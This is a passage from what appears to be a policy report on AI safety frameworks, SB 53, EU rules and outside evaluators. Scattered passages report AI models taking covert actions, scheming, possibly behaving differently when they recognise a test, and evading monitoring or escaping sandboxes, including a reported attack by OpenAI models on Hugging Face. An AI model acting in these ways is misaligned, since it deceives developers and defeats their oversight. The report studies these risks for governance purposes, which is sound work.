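| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | Yes |
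| Grok 4.20, several agents | April 2026 | Not measured | Unknown |

Every passing score from 2025 is between 43 and 49 percent, just below xAI's limit, possibly because of how xAI chose the limit. xAI published it on the same day as Grok 4's card, so it probably knew that its best model scored 43 percent and picked a round number above that. Similar models would then tend to score nearby. xAI also released two versions that scored above the limit, which it would not have done if it had been carefully steering its models under it.

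In any case, Grok 4.1 Thinking may have passed by chance. If the 1,000 questions are treated as a random sample, a score near one half has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the true rate could easily be 51 percent. A rule that accounted for this error would require a score of about 46 percent or lower, or would specify what happens when a result is too close to call.

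### Whether a number binds more

Critics usually worry that a hard limit will distort the measurement. Karnofsky, writing from inside Anthropic in a passage that Gallagher quotes, said the company's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a positive finding would have led to a costly slowdown. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result.

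xAI evidently felt much less pressure of this kind. It published a score of 71.9 percent under its own name and released the model anyway. The precise number did make the departure obvious. An outside critic with no access to the model needed only two documents and a few days to spot it, whereas nobody can settle whether OpenAI complied with its halt clause. But being caught cost xAI little. It had no regulator to answer to at that point, and it could ignore a critical essay. No lost customer or cancelled contract has been publicly linked to the episode.

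A numerical rule also leaves room for judgment, because somebody has to decide how to run the test. A second limit in xAI's framework required its systems to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. According to xAI, the filter that screens such questions for Grok 4.1 missed 3 percent of those on biology, but 20 percent when the user added an attack meant to evade it. The rule does not specify whether the test should include such attacks. The model might also refuse some of the questions that the filter misses, so even the higher figure does not prove that xAI exceeded the limit. In the card reporting these figures, xAI also disclosed that its earlier cards had reported refusal results from English prompts only, although it had described the test as covering six languages.

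Changes to the MASK test made later scores harder to interpret. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 27 percent on a modified version. The company gave no score for the mode in which several copies of the model work together, because the test's instructions interfere with those each copy receives. That is a fair technical reason, but it meant that xAI released a configuration to which it could not apply its own rule.

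### From a limit to an indicator

xAI kept the rule for most of a year. In December 2025, xAI (2025) issued a new version of the framework to comply with California's law on frontier AI, and the MASK limit was still there word for word, even though two releases had broken it. Keeping it was a slightly surprising choice, since the law made it riskier to depart from a published text.

Six months later, xAI (2026) replaced this text with a framework that has no MASK threshold or other numerical pass mark. Under the new framework, in effect since June 30, xAI promises to go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and the finding will reflect "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". This promise is stricter than the old text in one respect, because it covers development as well as release. But the framework refers to risk tiers and acceptance criteria without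 stating them, so outsiders can no longer compare a score with a limit.

xAI does not explain the removal in the new text. Much of the wording follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so the company may simply have rebuilt the document around a different template. It may also have seen that a number it had already missed twice was a legal liability. Both could be true.

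xAI still runs a regraded version of the test, called MASK-Rectified, which does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67 percent and describes the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports a rate of 1.90 percent for the successor model.

The regrading is defensible, because someone who asks a model to write a villain's speech is not deceived by the result. But xAI did not also publish scores under the old grading, so nobody can tell how much of the fall from 27 percent to below 2 percent came from more honest models and how much from a more lenient test. By then, a model would have had to get far worse to breach the old limit, so xAI could have kept that limit with little difficulty.

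### How good the promises are

xAI's rule was unusual in being precise enough to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study from the French nonprofit SaferAI, shows how unusual. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they gave a score, the supporting quotation and their reasons.

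Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A hypothetical company that matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, which gives a sense of what was already feasible.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice of any company |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
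| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The governance gap is the hardest to excuse because companies can copy most of the missing practices from other industries without new science. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of a senior executive responsible for risk. The low scores for setting limits are more understandable. No company reached 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, and most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions.

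Stelling and colleagues conclude that the wording is often too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its word. For example, companies say they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate". The researchers also found commitments that had become weaker with no clear justification, as later happened with xAI's MASK limit.

The scores warrant some caution. The criteria come from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and they hold a young industry to standards that other industries took decades to develop. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, that they checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that a company's practice may be better or worse than its text. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a promise will last. Anthropic's framework scored highest, but the company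 withdrew its pause commitment about two months later.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, shows how a developer can decide what vague wording in its own framework means. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appeared to require safeguards against the model acting harmfully of its own accord. According to Gallagher, OpenAI conceded in its system card that its measures might not seem to meet that standard. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both thought the text was clear. No independent body could settle the question before the release, so OpenAI's reading prevailed.

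### How often companies keep them

Far fewer people have studied whether companies do what they promised. The broadest study is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. It covers all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments, from the first seven in July 2023 to Apple a year later. The researchers turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about its conduct.

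The average score was a little over 50 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

The eleven companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights, because the study measures whether companies show that they keep their promises. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it scores the same as one that does nothing, and some secrecy about security is sensible. Still, outsiders need at least this evidence if they want to rely on the promises. The average also mixes frontier developers with signatories such as Adobe and Palantir, for which some commitments matter much less. And because the original commitments were loosely worded, the researchers had to decide what counted as keeping them. A company could reasonably dispute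 its score by disputing the rubric, much as Google disputed what counted as a release.

The two studies cannot be combined into one ranking, because a company can score well on keeping promises by making easy ones. xAI's limit would have rated well for its precision but poorly for its level, and the company then failed to meet it. Google's promise to report on its models was more useful to the public, but it had no deadline, which let Google publish late and still claim to have complied.

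## California's law requiring developers to follow their frameworks

xAI broke its own numerical limit twice in 2025, when no law required it to keep a promise of that kind. California has had such a law since January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They still write the text themselves and can still change it. The law therefore makes it riskier for a developer to depart from its framework but adds little to the cost of revising it.

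### What the statute requires

The law's main duties apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the computing total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

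The framework must deal with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

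A framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. But the developer only has to describe its approach to each. The act sets no thresholds or minimum safeguards, so a company could comply by describing a lax approach and following it.

| Duty | What a large developer must do | When |
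|---|---|---|
| Follow the framework | Implement it and comply with it | Always |
| Review the framework | Update it as appropriate | At least once a year |
| Explain revisions | Publish any material change with a justification | Within 30 days |
| Report on new models | Summarise the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | Before or at release |
| Report on internal use | Send a summary of catastrophic risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
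| Report critical safety incidents | Notify the same office | Within 15 days |

The law's deadline for reports on new models fills the gap that Google relied on when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. The law doesn't count access mainly for developing or evaluating a model as deployment, and a company might claim that exception for an "experimental" release. The company would have trouble defending that claim once millions of people were using the model for ordinary work.

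SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under the law to report the July attack on Hugging Face, which is not known to have injured anyone.

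Nobody has to approve a revision or find the justification convincing. The 30 days also seem to run from the change itself, so a developer might release a model under new terms before outsiders had seen them. It would then have to argue that it was complying with a text it hadn't yet published. When xAI dropped its honesty limit in June 2026, it gave no reason in the new framework. Unless it published one elsewhere, that seems inconsistent with even this light requirement.

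SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

Outsiders can rarely see what a company does with a model internally, so the law's protections for staff may matter as much as the published reports. Employees who work on these risks can report a violation to the attorney general, and the law bars the company from retaliating. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns within the company.

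### The size of the penalty

A developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year by August 2026. At that rate:

$40 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $110 million a day

$1 million ÷ $110 million ≈ 0.009 of a day, or about 13 minutes

When Gallagher criticised the cap on penalties, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, so the maximum penalty was equal to about 26 minutes of revenue. For a developer just over the $500 million annual revenue threshold, it would be equal to about 17 and a half hours.

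The act doesn't explain how to count violations. If a court treated each day of non-compliance as a separate violation, a model that stayed on the market for three months could cost its developer about $90 million, which is less than a day of OpenAI's revenue. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the exemption for good-faith statements. The earlier maximum would have equaled a little over two hours of OpenAI's revenue.

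A fine this small won't change many launch decisions by itself. The law probably has more effect by increasing the damage to a company's reputation when it departs from its framework, which made up nearly all of the cost of a departure in the worked example at the start. A journalist can now report that a company may have broken the law, which is a more serious charge than ignoring its own policy, and an employee who objects to a release can point to a legal duty.

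### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under the new law came within six weeks. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main hacking tests. These results didn't prove that the model had reached the High level in cybersecurity, but OpenAI could no longer rule that out, so it treated the model as High.

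*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project then alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework, and therefore the law. The dispute is about one line in a table in the Preparedness Framework. For each level of danger, one column explains the risk and the next lists the safeguards. For High cybersecurity, the list includes "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. These safeguards protect against a model causing harm of its own accord, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging their safety research.

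The list doesn't include how independently the model can work, but the column on risk does. OpenAI warns there that a model able to escape its sandbox or evade monitoring could undermine the company's control over every other risk if it also had long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project reads the list on its own and concludes that a High rating and large-scale internal use are enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI reads the list with the accompanying explanation and concludes that long-range autonomy is also required. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and that it would clarify its intended meaning in a later version.

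OpenAI had little else to rely on if its reading was wrong. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but it reviewed what a model had done only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, where it must show that its protections are sufficient.

The framework also has a separate entry on long-range autonomy, which calls for a safeguards report on misalignment if the model is also High or Critical in some category. This supports OpenAI's claim that it had the combination in mind. But if autonomy was already a condition of the cybersecurity rule, the separate entry would add little for a model like this one.

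The other passage is worse for OpenAI. The framework lists "the model cannot act autonomously" as an argument that a safeguards report can use, and OpenAI promises to find a way to measure how well each safeguard works. OpenAI therefore seems to have had to demonstrate low autonomy in a report. That would have been difficult, because OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

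OpenAI relied instead on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the field in tests of autonomous work. Some evidence in the system card supports the Midas Project's position. A US government testing centre saw the new model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours of analysis. Such progress is different from running an attack without direction, but it makes it harder to be confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

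Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Encode had sponsored SB 53, so he knew the law well and had an interest in seeing it enforced. He and The Midas Project have the better argument about the wording. But a court might read a rule more narrowly in light of its stated purpose, and OpenAI calls the items in the disputed column "guidelines".

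The disputed safeguards apply to large-scale internal use, although accounts of the case often describe the public release as the violation. OpenAI was evidently using its coding models internally, since it monitored that use. The framework doesn't define "large-scale", so the state would need company records or staff testimony to prove that the use qualified.

A sincere misreading might not be a complete defence, because SB 53's good-faith exemption covers what a company says about its compliance, not the duty to comply. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by changing the clause before the release and publishing its reasons. Instead, it left the text unchanged and explained on the day of the release what it had meant. SB 53 has rules for departing from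 a framework and for revising one, but none for announcing a new interpretation of existing text.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No ruling or penalty over the complaint is publicly known. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI covers the Hugging Face attack. If the suit relies on the duty to comply with a framework, a court may interpret a framework for the first time.

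The July attack had already revived the argument about who interprets the text. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Calvin and Johnston both argued that a model involved appeared to meet the definition of Critical, a classification OpenAI had not given it. SB 53 does not assign an outside body to decide such questions before a developer goes ahead.

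### Separate documents for legal duties

Anthropic had already reduced its exposure to this kind of complaint. On December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law. In the announcement, the company wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and might go beyond legal requirements.

OpenAI published its counterpart, the Frontier Governance Framework, on May 28, 2026, and designated it as both its official framework under the California law and the public summary of its framework under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". The Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of that policy.

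The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex predates this separation. The Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding, and in the reply that Nolan reported, OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the text but not its claim that the framework was binding. Today OpenAI could also answer a similar complaint by saying that it had at most broken a voluntary policy, unless the Frontier Governance Framework contained the same promise. In August, when OpenAI was deciding what to do about Astra, the clause requiring it to halt development of a Critical model was in the Preparedness Framework.

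A prosecutor could reply that SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and that the voluntary policies fit that description. A court might then decide that a company can't choose which of its documents count. Neither side can be sure until a court rules.

The ban on false statements is a more secure basis for enforcement, because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy on a particular model, the claim could violate the law. But the ban does much less to enforce promises, since a company that sincerely promises to pause and later changes its mind has not necessarily made a false statement.

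The easiest promises to enforce are therefore specific ones in the legal document about things that have already happened, such as running a named test before a release. xAI's honesty limit was a good example in the first half of 2026. It was in the framework xAI issued for the California law, so a model that exceeded it would have given the attorney general a much simpler case than the one against OpenAI. Even a missing score, such as the one for the multi-agent version of Grok 4.20, would have been easier to argue about in court than the meaning of "in conjunction with".

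### Do legal duties lead companies to promise less?

SB 53 gives developers a fairly clear incentive to write their frameworks in general terms. It requires them to describe their approach and penalises them for failing to follow it, so each precise promise adds some legal risk and brings no legal benefit.

Anthropic's behaviour fits this account. When it endorsed the bill in 2025, Anthropic said the requirements would formalise practices that it and other companies already followed, citing its own Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. It then submitted a different document, which Gallagher describes as significantly thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. She expects other companies to follow if the one with the strongest reputation for safety treats the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments".

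Anthropic had also argued that the law would stop companies from "quietly" abandoning their transparency commitments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025). Two months later, it withdrew its promise to pause. This was consistent with its argument, because it withdrew the promise openly and the promise was in the voluntary document. But the law did little to protect the promise that outsiders cared about most.

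SB 53 is a poor explanation for that withdrawal. Anthropic had already moved its legal duties into another document, so keeping the promise in the voluntary policy would have added little risk of a fine. The company said it withdrew the promise because of competition and the difficulty of the safeguards. The small fine also weakens the general theory that companies promise less to avoid penalties. If $1 million is too little to deter companies from departing from their frameworks, it should also be too little to make them write vaguer ones. Companies may worry more that a formal finding of non-compliance would hurt their reputation or their position in other lawsuits.

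Legal duties have made the frameworks broader in some respects. Anthropic's first list of the risks in its compliance framework covered cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The company had added harmful manipulation by the time of its *Voluntary Commitments* page. OpenAI's legal document also covers manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. The most likely reason for both additions is that the EU's code requires developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

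OpenAI also changed its definition of serious harm. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the legal document covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These thresholds are far lower than those in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI had little choice because the California statute uses the same figures.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found a similar pattern across the industry. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but the institute concluded that these had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, but Stelling and colleagues had found much the same faults in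 the 2025 frameworks. The law has probably led companies to write about more dangers without making firmer commitments on any of them.

One argument for allowing the separation anyway is that if every ambitious statement were enforceable, companies might publish only the legal minimum, and critics would lose the more detailed policies they now use to judge conduct. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, sees an advantage in a law that leaves the content of frameworks to developers, because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards.

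Gallagher accepts that lawmakers shouldn't write technical rules but doesn't think the companies should either. She points to financial auditing, where an independent board writes the accounting standards under a federal regulator's supervision. For AI, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed that governments set the required outcomes and license private bodies to work out the methods. No such arrangement exists for AI yet, but one could help where outside checking alone adds little, as in the chemical industry.

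### New York and the European Union

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53, while the European Union gives its regulator much stronger powers.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act, with a code of practice |
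| Date | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Revisions | Publish the new text and a justification | Publish the new text | Record the reasons and send the new text to the regulator |

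For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, the maximum European fine would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue, compared with 13 minutes under SB 53. The European Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and, in serious cases, order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, whereas SB 53 does not let California stop a release.

Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's code, but the duties in the AI Act apply to them either way. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. The code's safety chapter sets a requirement that California's law lacks. Signatories must ensure that the serious risks from a model "are acceptable" throughout the model's life, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which compares the code with developers' own frameworks. Each company proposes its own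 test of what is acceptable, but the regulator can challenge it.

The code also treats revisions more strictly. A signatory must log what it changed and why, and send the regulator an unredacted copy within five business days. It must also periodically assess whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has followed it. A company that weakened a threshold just before a launch would therefore have to explain the change to an official who could ask for the evidence. No fine over a safety framework is publicly known, and the Commission has only been able to impose one since August.

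The EU's code has already prompted some outside work. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a sample framework for an imaginary developer, with sections on what should trigger a reassessment and what the reassessment should contain. METR began with an earlier draft of the code, based the framework mainly on the code's safety chapter, and released the text for anyone to copy. This small investment followed a legal standard more than any single developer's promise.

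Evaluators and others who plan around the American laws also have to consider whether those laws will last. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose federal requirements for safety frameworks. OpenAI later proposed federal rules of its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal specified the removal of state laws in much more detail than the thresholds, measurement methods or assessment bodies. If Congress adopted only the removal of state laws, developers' duties under California law would end before comparable federal ones replaced them.

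### Deception, negligence and securities claims

SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, some with larger penalties. The closest precedent for using them to enforce a published framework comes from privacy law. American companies published privacy policies before most of them had to, and from the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated breaking those policies as a deceptive business practice. The FTC often can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating such an order.

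The FTC could treat a safety framework the same way. It would have to show that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions. That is easier to show for a promise about their personal data than for a clause on internal deployment that few of them will read. Business customers who chose a model partly for its safeguards might be more convincing witnesses. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC has not announced a case against any developer for breaking its framework.

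States have gone further than the FTC. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and ignored safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). A hundred violations would equal California's maximum for one, and a product with millions of users could produce many more. Florida's public case concerns harm to ChatGPT users, especially children, rather than thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it shows that a state can use ordinary consumer law to challenge a developer's statements about safety.

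After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states jointly demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The demand could lead to lawsuits, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI broke any law.

In a negligence claim, someone who has suffered harm argues that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Courts often look at what others in the industry do, though they don't treat common practice as conclusive. In a 1932 American case, a court held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them. SB 53 could help a claimant because the legislature declared that publishing and using frameworks was already "an industry best practice". A developer that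 had no framework, or ignored its own, would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

The claimant would still have to prove that the missing safeguard caused the harm. The developer could argue that its policy went beyond reasonable care, so breaking it was not negligent in itself. If courts rejected that argument too readily, they would give developers another reason to promise less. Florida's suit includes a negligence claim against a developer, but no court is known to have used a safety framework to set the standard of care.

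Securities law became relevant to Anthropic when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Investors can sue a listed company if it knowingly or recklessly makes a false statement that matters to the share price and they lose money when the truth comes out. Falsely saying "we tested this model as our policy requires" could support a claim, whereas "we take safety seriously" is probably too vague. Because investors must have lost money, these lawsuits are an unreliable way to enforce safety. If a developer skips a test to launch early, its shares may rise, and investors would have a claim only if the price later fell when the omission came to light, perhaps after an accident. No shareholder claim over a breach of a safety framework is publicly known.

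## Independent evaluators and the promise of outside testing

California's law requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but it can't ensure that any evaluator has a suitable test ready. Somebody has to pay to develop the test, often before knowing whether a developer will use it. Private evaluators have built a lot since 2023. The most prominent of them started before any safety framework existed and helped invent the frameworks.

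### A promise that depends on supply

Under its framework, OpenAI will work with outsiders to test a model's dangerous abilities if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". It will let outsiders test its safeguards if it thinks the release warrants it and "high quality third-party testing" is available. The Safety Advisory Group can also ask for a laboratory study in biology or an independent expert's opinion, but it doesn't have to.

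The conditions are understandable, because no company can promise to use a test that nobody has built. But they also give evaluators less reason to build one. An evaluator could spend a year on a test of hacking ability and then learn that OpenAI considers it unnecessary for the release or not good enough. The framework doesn't define "high quality". About a year later, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommended ways to design valid tests, which at least gave evaluators some idea of what the company wanted.

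Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to seek outside experts' feedback on its reports about capabilities and safeguards. This was firmer than OpenAI's wording, which depended on what was available, but experts can comment on a report without running any tests. Google DeepMind promised the least, saying in its first framework only that it would "explore" how to involve independent third parties. None of these clauses specified how many tests the developer needed, when it would need them or who would pay.

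Developers and evaluators have also disagreed about what limits outside testing. Anthropic staff have argued that no outside body could yet carry out a full audit, while METR staff have said that developers' reluctance to share access and information is a bigger obstacle than METR's own capacity. Both can be true, as in the bad outcome of the worked example at the start.

### What the evaluators built and who paid

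METR tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude in March 2023, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Anthropic published the first framework six months later. METR also says it introduced the idea of such policies, so its early work can't have been a response to them.

In December 2023, METR offered a bounty for difficult tasks that would test how well models work on their own. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Philanthropists paid for much of this work. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for a joint project with RAND on tests for dangerous capabilities, including about $17 million for METR. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months.

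METR takes no payment for assessing risks, though developers give it free access to models. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests that OpenAI and Apollo built together to count covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They found covert actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then trained OpenAI's o3 model to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent, although part of the fall may have occurred because the model recognised that it was being tested.

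Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests the hacking ability of AI models. OpenAI said in a survey answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given Pattern Labs, METR and Apollo early versions and final release candidates of o3. Irregular later published an assessment of GPT-5.

In biology, the nonprofit SecureBio created the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on practical virology that OpenAI and Anthropic have both used. According to *SecureBio*, a summary based on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the organisation also helped develop longer tasks in which a model must plan every step of obtaining a dangerous pathogen. Another test checks whether the model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening by companies that make DNA to order.

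OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or with free use of its models, though some decline. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that payment never depends on the result.

Developers have also paid for tests through a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The money was mainly for developing new ways to evaluate models and test them for dangerous abilities. It was a small sum, even in 2023, to spread across several dangers and many research groups.

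### Whether thresholds attracted the investment

Most of this work meets only some of the conditions for a matching investment:

| Investment | Timing | Fit with a threshold | Stated or apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of autonomous work | Began before any framework | Loose | Track dangerous abilities |
| Apollo's tests for scheming | Before and after OpenAI's 2025 framework | Partial | Prepare for a future risk |
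| Irregular's hacking tests | After the first frameworks | Fairly close | Measure hacking ability before release |
| SecureBio's longer biology tasks | After the first frameworks | Close | Support Anthropic's own assessment |
| AI Safety Fund | A month after the first framework | Loose | Help meet the 2023 White House commitments |

SecureBio's tasks are the best candidate for an outside investment that matches a developer's promise. They cover planning how to obtain a pathogen, which is part of the practical help with making a weapon that Anthropic's threshold concerns. But Anthropic partnered with SecureBio and used the tasks in its own assessment, so they may be an example of a developer arranging the tests it needs rather than an outsider spending money because it trusted the developer's promise.

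A threshold had its clearest effect on a smaller project, the outside review of OpenAI's tests on its open-weight model gpt-oss. Before releasing the model, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain it to reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity. Nobody would have asked this exact question without the High threshold. METR and other outsiders reviewed the experiments over several weeks, and OpenAI changed its method in response. It also published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected the others. The outsiders did not run their own tests, because few organisations outside the large AI companies have the computing equipment and expertise to do so.

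OpenAI describes METR's time horizon and SecureBio's virology test as supplements to the evaluations it runs under its framework. Its Safety Advisory Group can consider the results, but no particular score obliges the company to act. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. METR had been measuring autonomous work for years, but nobody had built the test that OpenAI's own category required. METR's time horizon doesn't establish whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack without direction.

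Some of METR's work would have gone ahead without any promise from a developer. In 2025 it tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without either company's involvement. Neither was on METR's December 2025 list of companies with safety frameworks.

The timing of the $71 million also counts against a strong effect, because METR raised it in roughly the six months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. If donors had been paying mainly for tests that would trigger such promises, they should have become more cautious. METR said the money would go toward studying autonomous abilities, AI systems that improve themselves, the monitoring of AI agents, and incidents. These plans correspond more closely to what models can do and what has gone wrong than to any one framework.

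METR has moved away from tests tied to a model's release, which is when most thresholds matter. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whole companies, including the most capable models they were using internally, and designed the exercise to be repeated whether or not a new model was coming out.

### When a test runs out of difficult tasks

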